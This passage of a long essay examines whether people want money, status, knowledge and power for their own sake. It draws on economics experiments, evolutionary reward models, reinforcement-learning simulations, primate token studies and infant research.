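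The experiment rules out a wish to control one's own earnings as the explanation, but it doesn't fully isolate the desire for power. Some people may like making choices, whoever the choices affect. Others may dislike leaving a choice to a stranger, which seemed to matter in the lottery experiment. Replacing the stranger with a coin toss would help test for that dislike here too.

People who would pay more cared less about equality between the two strangers, and were somewhat more favourable to army rule and to strong leaders who ignore parliament. This suggests a real taste for power, but the links were weak. Willingness to pay was also weakly related to scores on a questionnaire about wanting power, and this link was no longer statistically significant once Gomez-Martinez and Herz controlled for personality and background. Willingness to pay was more reliably related to scores on a questionnaire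 about wanting control over events in one's own life, which is a little surprising if the experiment measures only a desire to control other people.

### Power as a way to be left alone

Lammers and colleagues (2016) argue that people want power mostly to escape other people's influence. Someone who wants to be head of department may care less about telling colleagues what to do than about having no head above her. In nine studies across Europe, the United States and India, the researchers found that people wanted power more if they saw it as a source of autonomy, but not if they saw it as a source of influence over others.

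They also tested whether gaining autonomy or influence would reduce people's desire for power, and found that only autonomy did. If people wanted power for the sake of influence, one might expect gaining influence to satisfy them at least partly.

Earlier work by Ena Inesi and colleagues fits this account. Medical Xpress' *It's all about control* (2011) reports that people with little choice wanted powerful positions more than people with plenty of choice did. People who lacked power also wanted more choice. Power and choice thus seem to partly substitute for each other, as they would if people wanted both for a sense of control.

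The quenching test is less decisive than it looks. People who have just eaten a lot of bread want less cake, but that doesn't show that they wanted the cake only as a kind of bread. And if gaining influence doesn't weaken the desire for power, people may want influence without limit, rather than not want it at all. People who already had high status wanted slightly more of it, which doesn't show that they don't care about status. Participants may also find it easier to tell a researcher that they want freedom than that they want to control people.

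If people do seek power for autonomy, they may often be disappointed. *Does influence beget autonomy?* (Leach, Weick and Lammers, 2017) combined data from several hundred people and found that those with a lot of influence over others didn't have especially high autonomy. A chief executive, for example, can direct thousands of employees but still have to answer to her board, satisfy customers and keep to a full schedule. Someone who kept seeking promotion to gain autonomy could therefore go on wanting more power because she never got the autonomy, and to other people she would look much like someone who wanted power for its own sake.

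The two sides are partly answering different questions. Lammers and colleagues studied why people want powerful positions, which normally offer both autonomy and influence. The economists removed autonomy and tested whether people still wanted power. Roughly a third of the students did, and perhaps a somewhat larger share of the online sample, but most of these people would pay only small amounts for it. A desire for autonomy can't easily explain why a student would pay a dollar to set the earnings of someone who had no influence over her. But it probably explains more of the ordinary desire for promotion than a desire for power itself does, because most people in these experiments wouldn't pay anything for power alone, and some would pay to avoid it.

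Small stakes may also make the desire look weaker than it is. Setting a stranger's pay once, in secret, gives someone much less power than running a company or a country. Gomez-Martinez and Herz expect the desire to be stronger where power is broader. They may be right, but broader power also brings more money, status and freedom, so it would be harder to show that people wanted the power itself.

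### Why leaders are a poor sample

Anyone who judged human nature from presidents and chief executives would probably conclude that nearly everybody loves power. But people who love power are more likely to seek such jobs. Suppose that 30 per cent of people have a taste for power, and that this makes them five times as likely to rise to the next level of an organisation. After one round of promotion they make up

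(0.3 × 5) / (0.3 × 5 + 0.7)

or 68 per cent of those promoted. After a second round they make up 91 per cent. The factor of five is invented, but even a modest advantage grows quickly over several rounds. People who would pay to avoid deciding for others presumably drop out early, and so do many who find that they don't enjoy it.

Leaders' behaviour is also hard to interpret because of their position. A minister who clings to office may love power, or she may fear prosecution, believe in her policies or have no other career. Holding power may also change what people want, so someone who has governed for twenty years may not have the desires she started with.

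Jurors are a better sample, since many courts summon them at random and give them power over a stranger. Many people try to avoid jury service, though they may mind the lost wages more than the responsibility.

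## Why natural selection would make people want the means

Natural selection favours whatever leads to the most surviving descendants. Stores of food, status, knowledge and power probably all helped our ancestors leave more of them. But a creature that wanted only descendants, and worked out what would help it have them, could have pursued each of these only as far as it helped. Such a creature wouldn't pay money to see a lottery result a few seconds early or to set a stranger's earnings. So their usefulness to our ancestors doesn't by itself explain why anybody would want these things for their own sake.

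People aren't like that creature. Rayo and Robson point out in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (2012) that fertility fell as incomes rose in modern times. People could have afforded more children but spent the money on other things.

### What nobody can work out in one lifetime

Our ancestors often didn't know which acts would lead to descendants, so wanting only descendants would not have worked well for them. For example, a couple's children do better if the parents' immune systems are compatible. Nobody is born knowing this, but according to Rayo and Robson, compatible mates seem to smell good to each other. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) gives the example of a single random sexual encounter, which leads to a birth about 2 per cent of the time, depending on the partner's age and health. Selection can more easily strengthen sexual desire than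 produce a brain that contains these figures from birth.

Experience is too slow to teach people which things help them have children, an argument that Samuelson and Swinkels credit to the economist Arthur Robson. Suppose a woman judged foods only by how many children she had. She would eat about a thousand meals a year and perhaps have six children in her life, so she would die long before she found out which foods were good for her. If certain nutrients taste good to her, she learns something from every meal.

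People with desires would do better than people to whom selection had given a fixed response to every situation. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, helps explain why. He studies a problem like choosing between slot machines whose odds nobody knows. A creature with an inborn way of scoring the results can quickly adapt to any set of machines, while one with an inborn instruction to play the left-hand machine does badly as soon as another machine pays better. The creature that scores results can adapt even if it follows a simple rule of thumb and has no beliefs about probabilities.

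Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson ignores other ideas about how behaviour evolved. Specialised mechanisms and quick rules of thumb are obvious alternatives, since someone who jumps back from a snake may not be assigning values to different options.

### A bonus for eating

Samuelson and Swinkels show with a small model why selection would attach rewards to acts as well as to results. A creature finds some food that is risky to get. If it eats, it survives to reproduce with probability p, and if it doesn't, with probability q. It has a clue about each probability, and it turns both clues into estimates by the same rule, even if one clue is much more reliable. Survival is worth 1 to the creature, and the act of eating carries a bonus of y, so it eats when

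estimate of p + y > estimate of q

If the creature reads its clues correctly, the best bonus is zero. Otherwise, the best bonus is the one that makes it indifferent between eating and not eating exactly when the two are, on average, equally good for it.

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the creature sees it exactly. The true value of q is always 1/3, but the creature's clue about q is pure noise, also anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose that p is 0.5 and the clue suggests that q is 0.7. Without a bonus, the creature goes hungry, although eating would have been safer. In general, when its estimate of p exceeds its estimate of q by t, the true difference averages

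1/6 + t/2

This is zero when t is −1/3, so the best bonus is 1/3. The creature in the example now compares 0.83 with 0.7, and eats.

| | Chance of surviving to reproduce |
|---|---|
| No bonus for eating | 50.0% |
| Bonus of 1/3 | 52.5% |
| No bonus, but the creature knows q | 55.6% |

The bonus also causes mistakes. If p is 0.2 and the clue suggests that q is 0.4, the creature eats when it shouldn't. But the bonus prevents more mistakes than it causes, and makes up for a little under half of what the creature loses through ignorance.

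The bonus therefore depends on how badly the creature misjudges an act's usefulness, not on how useful the act is. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that courtship needs no reward of its own if people like sex and know that courtship leads to it. By the same reasoning, people need no built-in reward for status or power if they can see what these bring. The case for a built-in desire is strongest where the benefit is hard to see or comes too late to learn from, as is often true of exploring.

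Fear of snakes illustrates this. Suppose a swamp full of poisonous snakes kills one visitor in 1,000, and the others notice nothing. A poisonous mushroom kills two in 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is more dangerous each time, but nearly everyone who eats it learns that it is poisonous and stops eating it. Someone who crosses the swamp every day gets no warning before the bite that kills him. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why many people fear snakes, even ones they know to be harmless, while few people fear mushrooms.

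The model shows that selection will usually attach rewards to some intermediate acts, but it doesn't predict which ones. In another of the paper's examples, the best bonus is negative, so the creature does better with a slight distaste for the act. To explain a love of status with this model, one would first have to show that our ancestors tended to underestimate what status was worth to them.

### Opening empty boxes

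Singh and colleagues tested thousands of reward functions on a simulated animal that learns by trial and error, to find which worked best. The animal's fitness, which stood for its reproductive success, was the number of times it ate.

The animal lived on a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms with gaps between them. Two of the four corners held a box, and the boxes stayed in the same places all its life. The animal could move one square at a time, open a box or eat. A closed box contained food, but the food stayed for only one step after the animal opened the box, so the animal had to eat it immediately. An open box had a 10 per cent chance of closing again at each step.

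Each reward function gave the animal a number between −1 and 1 at every step, depending on whether it was hungry and whether each box was open, half-open or closed. (A box was half-open for the one step when the animal could eat from it.) The researchers compared 54,000 such functions. In the more revealing version of the experiment, the animal lived for 20,000 steps, with no food for the first 10,000.

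| Situation | Winning reward function | Best function that rewarded only eating |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, a box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The winning function made opening a box attractive even when the box was empty. A half-open box still brought a small penalty, but the usual penalty for being hungry was five times as large, so an animal trying to minimize its penalties would open boxes. When food was available from the start, the winning function gave opening a box a positive reward of 0.1 or 0.2.

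For the first half of its life, the animal gained no fitness from this, because there was no food yet. But it was learning the way to the boxes from every part of its grid, so when the food arrived, it began eating at close to its full rate straight away. An animal rewarded only for eating had no reason to learn where the boxes were until the food arrived, and it lost time finding them.

Opening boxes leads to food on every grid, so the reward for opening them can be inborn, but each animal has to learn where its own boxes are. This desire is clearly inborn, because the animal opened boxes for thousands of steps before food ever followed.

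The reward for a means has to be the right size. Some of the losing reward functions led the animal to keep both boxes open even more often than the winning one did, but the animal then didn't stop to eat. Singh and colleagues saw the same thing in another simulation, where only eating counted towards fitness but a thirsty animal couldn't eat. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on eating penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, and with a much larger one the animal spent so much time drinking that it ate less.

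### Curiosity as a remedy for bad planning

A further simulation produced something like curiosity. A bird lived on nine squares that formed three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor, and the bird couldn't see it until it got there. The researchers let the reward function include a bonus for novelty:

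1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the bird last made the same move from the same square. Repeating a move after one step earns nothing, and repeating it after ten steps earns 0.9.

The best reward function gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating only 0.147. Birds with this function ate 409 worms on average in 10,000 steps, while birds that moved at random ate about 61 and birds rewarded only for eating ate about one.

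The last group did so badly because the birds planned as if they could see everything that mattered, so they expected to find food where they had found it before, and got stuck. All the birds had this flaw, but a strong desire for novelty kept the curious ones moving. As in Samuelson and Swinkels' model, an extra reward makes up for a creature's limited understanding. A bird that could remember where it had already looked would have needed that reward less.

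Singh and colleagues accept that rewarding only eating would eventually be enough for an animal with a good learning method, a long enough life and a world that stayed the same. Their simulated animals lived too briefly or planned too poorly for that. The same assumption seems fair for our ancestors, who also had short lives and changing surroundings. Whether real evolution would find the best rewards is less clear, because the researchers tried nearly every combination on a short list, which selection can't do. In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) used a method closer to evolution, mutating and recombining small programs, and also found reward functions that improved learning.

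### Why enough keeps moving

A reward for getting wealth would explain why people want it, but not why so many rich people keep wanting more. In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2007) suggest an explanation in which happiness is a tool for comparing options. An earlier version (Rayo and Becker, 2005) gives the argument in detail.

They assume that the brain can produce only so much happiness, and that people can't tell two options apart if the difference in expected happiness is too small. Suppose that happiness runs from 0 to 10 and people notice differences of 0.1 or more. If the scale has to cover every harvest from 0 to 1,000 pieces of fruit, each piece adds 0.01, and a forager can't tell two trees apart unless one yields at least ten more pieces. If she can expect about 100 pieces today, the scale is much more useful if it covers only 90 to 110. Each piece then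 adds 0.5, and she can notice a difference of a fifth of a piece. The eye adjusts similarly when its pupil widens in the dark.

In the model, the best arrangement is even more extreme. A person gets all the happiness if her result reaches what she could expect from the best choice available, and none if it falls short. (Rayo and Becker get a smoother curve if they assume that very high and very low moods strain the body.) This benchmark has to move as what she can expect changes.

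If good fortune tends to last, a person's own last result is the best guide to what she can expect now. If everyone faces the same weather, her neighbours' harvests show how much of her own was due to the weather. When both are true, the benchmark is

own last result + (neighbours' result now − neighbours' last result)

Suppose a woman earned £50,000 last year, and her neighbours' average income has since risen from £60,000 to £66,000. Her benchmark is now £56,000, so a rise to £54,000 disappoints her. If nobody's income changes the following year, her benchmark falls to £54,000 because she has got used to her richer neighbours, and the same income satisfies her.

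Happiness in this model always returns to the same average, however rich a person becomes. Someone who hoped that a larger fortune would make her permanently happier would keep being disappointed, and might conclude that she needed an even larger one. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, argue that selection may even favour overestimating how much satisfaction a choice will bring. A person who doesn't foresee that success will raise her benchmark has no reason to hold back today in order to be more easily pleased tomorrow.

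This could help explain why an executive wants another bonus, but it fits the retired bookkeeper less well. She knows her balance will grow by £500 each month, so her benchmark should already include that growth and, under the model, she has no reason to be pleased by it.

Caring about the neighbours' income also differs from wanting status. In the model, a person uses other people's results only to judge how well she could have done, and gains nothing from their respect. That might explain why some people compare themselves with others even on insurance, but not why people would give up money for applause. Learning could also produce much the same pattern without any special adaptation, since a brain that learns from the difference between what it expected and what it got will soon stop responding to results it expects.

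### What genes can point at

All of these models assume that a reward can depend on whatever matters. The simulated animal's reward function had direct access to whether a box was half-open, but genes have no such access to "status" or "money". The AI researcher Alex Turner has argued that this is a serious problem for many claims about built-in desires. Genes can easily make sweetness rewarding, because everyone's tongue has receptors for it in the same place. But a person's idea of status forms over years of dealing with other people, in brain cells whose connections depend on her experiences. The genome was fixed before any of this, so it can't specify which cells to connect to a reward.

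This seems decisive against an inborn desire for money as such. It is weaker against the other three desires, because genes can build a detector for something without building in an idea of it. The detector only has to respond to simple cues that usually accompany that thing. Some evidence suggests that humans are born with a face detector that responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle. Mice have a detector for swooping birds that responds to any dark patch growing larger overhead.

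Crude signals like these could then steer learning. Suppose a baby finds it rewarding when a face turns towards her, meets her gaze and smiles. She will learn what makes people do this, and as she grows up she will learn more complicated ways, such as being funny, being good at football or knowing things that others want to know. In time she forms an idea of being admired, which attracts her because the inborn signals have so often come with it. One proposal is that the older parts of the brain find the right learned idea in roughly this way, by detecting which patterns in the newer parts tend to be active at the same time as their own simple detectors.

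The desire for control could start from an even simpler signal, such as something happening just after the baby moves. She can notice that a rattle makes a noise whenever she shakes it without having any idea of power. Curiosity may depend least on the outside world. The simulated bird's bonus for novelty depended only on a record of its own moves, and Singh and colleagues point out that animals' internal workings vary much less between individuals than their surroundings do. Internal signals that an animal hasn't done something lately, or didn't expect what happened, are therefore a good basis for an inherited reward.

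This reply keeps the claim that some desires are built in, but makes those desires much less specific. If selection supplied only a liking for attentive faces, adults have learned to want most of what they mean by status. The inborn signals are also crude, so they can respond to things that do the person no good, just as a herring gull chick begs from a knitting needle. For example, a detector for smiling faces would respond to an applauding audience of strangers whom the person will never see again.

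### Which desires the models cover

| | Money | Status | Knowledge | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuelson and Swinkels | Only through older goods, such as food | Perhaps only as a means | Not modelled | Not modelled |
| Simulations by Singh and colleagues | Not modelled | Not modelled | Yes, as exploring | Partly, as handling objects |
| Rayo and Becker | Why people want more | Comparison, but not respect | Not modelled | Not modelled |
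| Rayo and Robson | As a means | Yes, as prestige | Not modelled | Not modelled |

The economists disagree about status. Rayo and Robson call money the clearest example of a means, but they list prestige, alongside food and sex, among the things people want as ends in themselves. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that people may understand social life better than they understand the dangers of hunting, and they mention status as something people invest in partly because it leads to sex. If they are right, selection had less need to make status rewarding in itself. Neither passage is much evidence, because Rayo and Robson take their list from another writer, and Samuelson and Swinkels mention status only in passing, in a footnote.

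None of the models covers power over other people. The simulated animal liked to open boxes, but it was alone on its grid. To extend Samuelson and Swinkels' argument to power, someone would have to show that our ancestors tended to pass up chances to control others when taking them would have left more descendants. Our ancestors could easily have made the opposite mistake and tried for power too often. A person who tries to seize power and fails may be killed for it, so a creature that overestimated its chances would leave more descendants if it disliked trying.

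## How a lifetime of learning can turn means into ends

If genes can't build in a desire for money as such, people must come to want it during their lives. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), the philosopher John Stuart Mill suggested that this happens through association. Money is at first no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and people want it only for what it buys. But they use it to get what they want so often that they come to want money itself. Many people come to want to possess it more than to use it, and this desire can keep growing while their desires for the things it buys fade.

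Mill gave much the same account of power and fame. Both seem to bring a little immediate pleasure, which money doesn't, but he thought they attract people mainly because they help so much in getting everything else. Association can then make people want power and fame more than any of the things they help to get.

This was awkward for Mill, who was arguing that people desire nothing except happiness. He answered that money can become part of a person's happiness instead of a means to it, as music is for someone who loves music. G. E. Moore, in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), called this a glaring contradiction, because if people want money for its own sake, then pleasure isn't the only thing they want. But even if Mill was wrong that pleasure is the only end, he could still be right that association turns means into ends.

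A more relevant objection is that association explains how a desire began but doesn't show that the desire no longer depends on what its object is useful for. Suppose the bookkeeper loves her balance because money has so often brought her food and warmth. Her love may now be independent of those benefits, or it may fade as soon as money stops buying them. While money still buys them, she would probably feel the same in either case. Mill relied on observing himself and other people, which can't easily distinguish these possibilities. Even the growth of desire he noted in later life has another possible explanation, since old people have more reason to fear medical bills.

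### A token that stops paying

Temporal-difference learning, the method that corrects each estimate in the light of the next one, gives the simplest account of how a means gains value:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the learned value of the current situation, r is any reward that arrives, and V(s′) is the learned value of the next situation. The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The part in square brackets is the prediction error, which is how much better or worse things went than the learner expected, and α (alpha) sets how far the learner corrects its estimate each time.

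Suppose an animal lifts a handle to get a token, then swaps the token for food worth 1. The handle and the token both start with a value of 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. On the first trial, the token's value rises to 0.5 × 1, or 0.5. On the second, the food is worth only 0.5 more than expected, so the token's value rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) to 0.75. The handle never produces food directly, but on the second trial it leads to a token already worth 0.5, so the handle's value rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.23. After the fifth trial, the tokens can no longer be swapped for food.

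| Trial | Food? | Value of the token | Value of the handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| 6 | No | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 7 | No | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 8 | No | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 9 | No | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 10 | No | 0.03 | 0.16 |

The handle's value still rises on the sixth trial, because the animal gets its token before it finds out that the token is worthless. So an animal may keep working for a while after the work has stopped being useful. The decline takes longer with a smaller α. If α is 0.01, the token loses half its value after 69 trials without reward. But under this rule, the values of both the handle and the token eventually fall to zero.

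They do so because the rule changes only learned values, not the reward function, which contains food but no tokens. For Mill to be right, repeated association would have to add the token to the reward function. If having a token came to be worth 0.2 regardless of food, its value would fall when the food stopped but level off at 0.2. The removal test can therefore distinguish plain learning, in which the desire for a useless token disappears, from Mill's account, in which it settles at some lower level.

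### Chimpanzees on wages

Several experiments on other primates come close to this test. In the 1930s John Wolfe, a psychologist at Yale, trained six young chimpanzees to put poker chips into a vending machine that gave a grape for each one. According to *Payday for Primates* (1947), a popular account in Natural History, the chimpanzees would lift heavy weights for chips as readily as for grapes. Velt stopped working if he had to wait an hour to spend his chips, but Moos and Bimba kept working even when they couldn't spend theirs until the next day.

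Moos once earned 185 chips in ten minutes by lifting an 18-pound handle, which looks like overearning, but he worked much less if he already had some chips. When Wolfe gave him 30 at the start, he lifted the handle only 13 times, and repeat tests gave the same result. If Moos had been aiming for a fixed number of chips, the gift should have reduced his lifts by 30, but it reduced them by well over a hundred. He seems to have worked hard mainly when he had no chips, very unlike the rich Americans who kept adding to fortunes they couldn't spend.

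The chimpanzees also spent their chips rather than hoarding them. Bula, who shared a cage with Bimba, took nearly all the chips for herself, but when the vending machine arrived she spent them on slices of orange. The animals chose chips according to what they needed at the time. Thirsty ones passed over the grape chips for red chips, which bought water. When Wolfe put a white rat on the floor beside Bula, she grabbed a yellow chip, which bought a ride back to her home cage. If each chip had a single learned value, as in the table above, a sudden fright shouldn't have changed which one she wanted, so she apparently knew what the yellow chip was for.

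Cowles followed Wolfe's work in 1937 with a study of tokens as an incentive for learning. His two chimpanzees quickly learned a task for either tokens or food, though one did better for food (De Petrillo, Caroli and colleagues, 2019, *Evolutionary origins of money categorization and exchange*). Later researchers have used tokens that an animal can't pick up. In *Inhibitory Control, Shifting, and Working Memory Updating Domains form Cognitive Phenotypes*, monkeys earned green circles on a screen that filled a bar, and got water when it was full. A liking for handling small objects, one of the older motives in the drug theory of money, can't explain why the monkeys worked for the circles.

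The evidence on whether animals save tokens is mixed. In one task, a pile of food or tokens grows for as long as the animal leaves it alone. Beran and Parrish (2021), in *Non-human primate token use shows possibilities but also limitations*, report that chimpanzees let token piles grow as large as food piles, while capuchin monkeys built up fewer tokens than pieces of food. *Are monkeys able to plan for future exchange?* describes a harder task, in which capuchins and Tonkean macaques had to collect tokens, keep them for 20 or 30 minutes, and carry them into the next compartment to exchange for food. They mostly failed. We might expect a monkey that had become attached to its tokens to carry them along even if it wasn't planning to exchange them.

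### When tokens lose their value

De Petrillo and colleagues tested six capuchins that had long been able to exchange a kind of token for a piece of peanut. Every 15 seconds, an experimenter held out her hand and asked for a token, but now gave nothing in return. All six monkeys eventually stopped handing over tokens, as plain learning predicts. The quickest stopped after four sessions and 36 tokens, while the slowest took 26 sessions and handed over 347.

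The researchers then scattered 40 objects on the floor: ten of these worthless tokens, 20 tokens of two kinds that still earned peanut, and ten objects that had never earned anything. The monkeys returned far more of the tokens that still earned peanut. They returned the worthless tokens about as rarely as the objects that had never earned anything, and in eight of the ten sessions they were slower to return them. These results show no sign that the worthless tokens had kept any of their appeal.

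However, the experiment measured how readily a monkey gives a token up, so it couldn't distinguish a monkey that had come to love its tokens for their own sake from one that had lost interest in them. Loss of interest is the more likely explanation. When De Petrillo and colleagues tested these monkeys with tokens that still worked, almost none managed to swap a food they moderately liked, such as a sunflower seed, for a token that would buy a food they liked better. A more direct test would be to see whether monkeys would work to earn tokens that used to buy food. Wolfe's chimpanzees refused to work for brass slugs, but those slugs had never bought anything.

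One of the six capuchins, Sandokan, handed over 285 worthless tokens before he stopped. The researchers later began rewarding him for the same kind of token again, and within six sessions he was reliably exchanging it. His interest in the token evidently depended on what he could get for it.

The best candidate for an animal that traded for the sake of trading is Trader, a capuchin that a psychologist bought from the San Diego zoo in the 1930s. Trader learned to exchange coloured chips for different foods. He wouldn't eat bread, but he sometimes handed in the green chips that bought it, and even yellow chips that bought nothing, usually when he was already full. This would fit Lea and Webley's idea that exchange is enjoyable in itself. But Trader had once earned peanuts by offering visitors bits of straw, so he had good reason to think that almost anything might get him food. He also threw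 a tantrum when the psychologist accepted one worthless scrap after another without giving him a peanut.

### People with worthless money

People can learn from a newspaper that their money has become worthless, without first trying and failing to spend it. They can also recognise useless money quickly. De Petrillo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people's brain activity differed between valid and invalid coins within about 175 milliseconds of seeing them, whether or not the coins were familiar. This doesn't show whether people stop wanting money once they recognise that it is useless.

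Withdrawing a currency is a poor test of whether people love money for itself. When the euro replaced the franc and the mark, people could exchange their old notes, so a miser lost only the particular pieces of paper. People who kept a few old notes may have wanted them as souvenirs.

Severe inflation is closer to the capuchin experiment because it destroys the savings themselves. People do seem to lose interest in a currency that inflation has made worthless, as the German banknotes used for kindling suggest. But someone who loves wealth for its own sake would switch to dollars as quickly as someone who wants money only for what it buys. Separating the two motives would require people for whom *all* money had become useless, and inflation never goes that far. The retired bookkeeper is a better case, because more money of any kind is useless to her.

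### What could make the desire last

One thing that could keep a learned desire alive is that its owner never tests it. The token's value fell because the animal kept trying to spend it. The bookkeeper doesn't spend her savings, so they never fail to buy anything. In the formula, a month of holding money brings no reward, but it leads to another month of holding money, which has the same high value. The update then becomes

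V ← V − α(1 − γ)V

If α is 0.1 and γ is 0.99 a month (both invented), the learned value of her savings falls by a tenth of one per cent each month and takes nearly 58 years to halve. If she instead kept handing over money and getting nothing for it, the value would halve after about seven purchases. So ordinary learning can produce a desire that lasts for the rest of her life, provided that she keeps the money in the bank. In practice this would be hard to distinguish from an intrinsic desire, although a run of failed purchases could largely destroy it.

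This explanation works only if her feeling that money is good to have does not fully respond to her knowledge that she will never need to spend it. Bula's dash for the yellow chip suggests that even a chimpanzee can take account of what a token will get her. If the saver fully used what she knows, she would stop valuing the savings without first having to be disappointed. It is plausible that her feeling persists despite her knowledge, since many people feel afraid on a glass floor that they know is safe.

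Habit can also keep behaviour going. Mill distinguished will from desire, and argued that a person may go on doing from habit what he once did because he wanted to. He thought, too, that we often desire a thing only because we are in the habit of pursuing it. If so, decades of saving could make a person want to save. Mill offered no evidence for this beyond observation, and it is hard to tell whether habits create desires or people form habits around things they already want.

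A child may also learn that money is good by watching what it does for others, before she has any of her own. Macaques can do something similar, according to *Macaque Monkeys Can Learn Token Values from Human Models through Vicarious Reward*. Wild macaques in Bali steal tourists' belongings and trade them back for food. Behaviorist Book Club, summarising a 2021 study by Leca and colleagues, reports that older monkeys were better at this, although nobody had trained them.

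Family and neighbours may go on praising a saver's thrift long after she has enough money. Her saving then still earns their approval, so her desire for money could remain a means. But suppose she has come to think of herself as thrifty and would be ashamed to stop saving even if nobody knew. That shame would be an internal penalty that doesn't depend on money buying anything. Even so, she may want thrift for its own sake, with her savings as a part of it. Offering her a large unearned sum would be one way to test whether she loves money or thrift. She should be delighted if she loves money, but the sum may not mean much to her if she loves thrift.

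## Which of the four desires are built in and which are learned

Natural selection might have built in a love of exploring, of being respected or of having control, and learning might have produced any of the four desires. Since either explanation can account for so much, the most useful evidence comes from cases where they predict different things.

| Kind of evidence | If the desire is built in | If people learn the desire |
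|---|---|---|
| Age of onset | It can appear before a child has had time to learn its use | It appears only after the thing has led to other rewards |
| Other species | Related animals probably share it | Animals show it only where the thing has paid off for them |
| Twins | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Cultures | It appears even where the thing brings little | Its strength depends on what the thing brings |
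| After the use ends | It stays | It fades, though perhaps slowly |

Twin studies belong in the table only because people often take heritability as a measure of how inborn something is.

### The first two years

Evidence of curiosity appears earliest in life. In an experiment described in *Dynamic facial expressions of emotions are discriminated at birth*, 18 newborns watched a happy or disgusted face until they lost interest. They then looked at a new expression for 30.7 seconds on average, and at the familiar one for 22.8. Thirteen of the 18 looked longer at the new one. If newborns had no preference, 13 or more would still do so about 5 per cent of the time, so the experiment isn't very strong evidence by itself. But *Novelty, attention, and challenges for developmental psychology* cites several other studies in which newborns turned towards novelty.

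A baby may look at something new without wanting to know about it, because its response to the old face may simply have worn out, as people stop noticing a smell. *What do We Know about Neonatal Cognition?* concludes from renewed looking only that newborns can remember a sight and tell it from another. Still, newborns have had almost no chance to learn that new sights are useful, so their bias towards them must be largely inborn. This bias could be the start of curiosity, much like the novelty bonus that kept Singh and colleagues' simulated birds exploring.

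Babies begin to enjoy making things happen within a couple of months of birth. Watson and Ramey (1972) gave eight-week-olds a mobile that turned when they moved their heads on the pillow. After a few days the babies were smiling and cooing at it. Babies whose mobile turned regardless of what they did smiled and cooed much less, so the first group weren't just enjoying the movement. By 10 to 12 weeks, babies also learn to kick to make a mobile move, according to *A framework for infants' emerging affect-cognition interface*. Eight-week-olds may already have learned that crying brings milk, but moving a mobile has never brought them food, so they probably didn't learn to enjoy it that way.

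Infants seem to notice rank later. Thomsen, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2011), in *Big and Mighty*, showed infants a cartoon in which a large block and a small block got in each other's way. Infants of ten months and older looked longer when the large block gave way, as if this surprised them, but eight-month-olds didn't. Thomas, Thomsen and colleagues (2018) found that toddlers preferred a puppet that others gave way to, but not one that got its way by force. Toddlers therefore seem to distinguish something like prestige from dominance.

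Neither experiment shows that young children want rank for themselves. A toddler may prefer the winning puppet because it looks like a useful friend. A ten-month-old has also lived with much larger people for long enough to learn that large people get their way.

Of the four desires, the desire for money most clearly develops late, because children have to learn what money is for before they can want it as money.

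### Giving monkeys a new rank

Many animals give up food or water to get information sooner, which is good evidence that curiosity is older than our species. Monkeys want tokens only after training. Rank is harder to interpret, because in most animals it depends on dominance rather than respect.

Rank affects monkeys' bodies. Studies linking people's status to their health can't easily show which causes the other, but a macaque experiment avoided this problem by changing the animals' ranks. The researchers put 45 captive females into nine new groups of five, adding them one at a time, and those added earlier tended to rank higher. After a year, the researchers formed new groups so that many of the monkeys changed rank, and followed them for another year.

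Low-ranking monkeys suffered more harassment, and high-ranking ones took part in more grooming. In natural killer cells, which attack infected cells, the activity of 1,676 genes varied with rank. Rank affected about 80 per cent of these genes in the same direction in both years, although the monkeys had swapped positions. When the researchers added part of a bacterium to blood samples, cells from low-ranking monkeys had a stronger inflammatory response.

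So rank can cause changes in the immune system, at least in captive females. Natural selection could act on these changes if they affected survival. But the researchers tested blood samples and didn't follow the monkeys to see which fell ill. *Adaptive immune responses to vaccination reflect social status at first exposure* describes a later experiment that changed the ranks of 47 females and measured their responses to vaccines, which is closer to a practical outcome.

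High-ranking animals aren't always healthier. *Effects of Lifelong Low Social Status on Inflammatory Markers* followed 27 female macaques from infancy and found that their ordinary levels of inflammation and the stress hormone cortisol didn't differ by rank. In some species, high-ranking animals have weaker defences. *The costs of dominance* gives the example of the European wrasse, a fish in which dominant males carry more of one intestinal parasite.

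Even a large health benefit from high rank wouldn't show that macaques want rank. In the experiment, differences in grooming helped to explain rank's effect on a third of the affected genes in natural killer cells, and differences in harassment helped to explain its effect on 8 per cent. A monkey that wanted only to be groomed and not harassed would therefore get many of the same benefits. A female's rank can also stay the same for many years, and even across generations. If trying to rise rarely works, selection would do little to favour it.

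### Respected men have more children

Selection could have favoured a desire for rank in humans only if high rank brought our ancestors more descendants. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combined 288 results from 46 studies, counting strength, hunting skill, wealth and political influence as signs of status. The correlation between status and reproductive success averaged 0.19, so status accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation in men's reproductive success.

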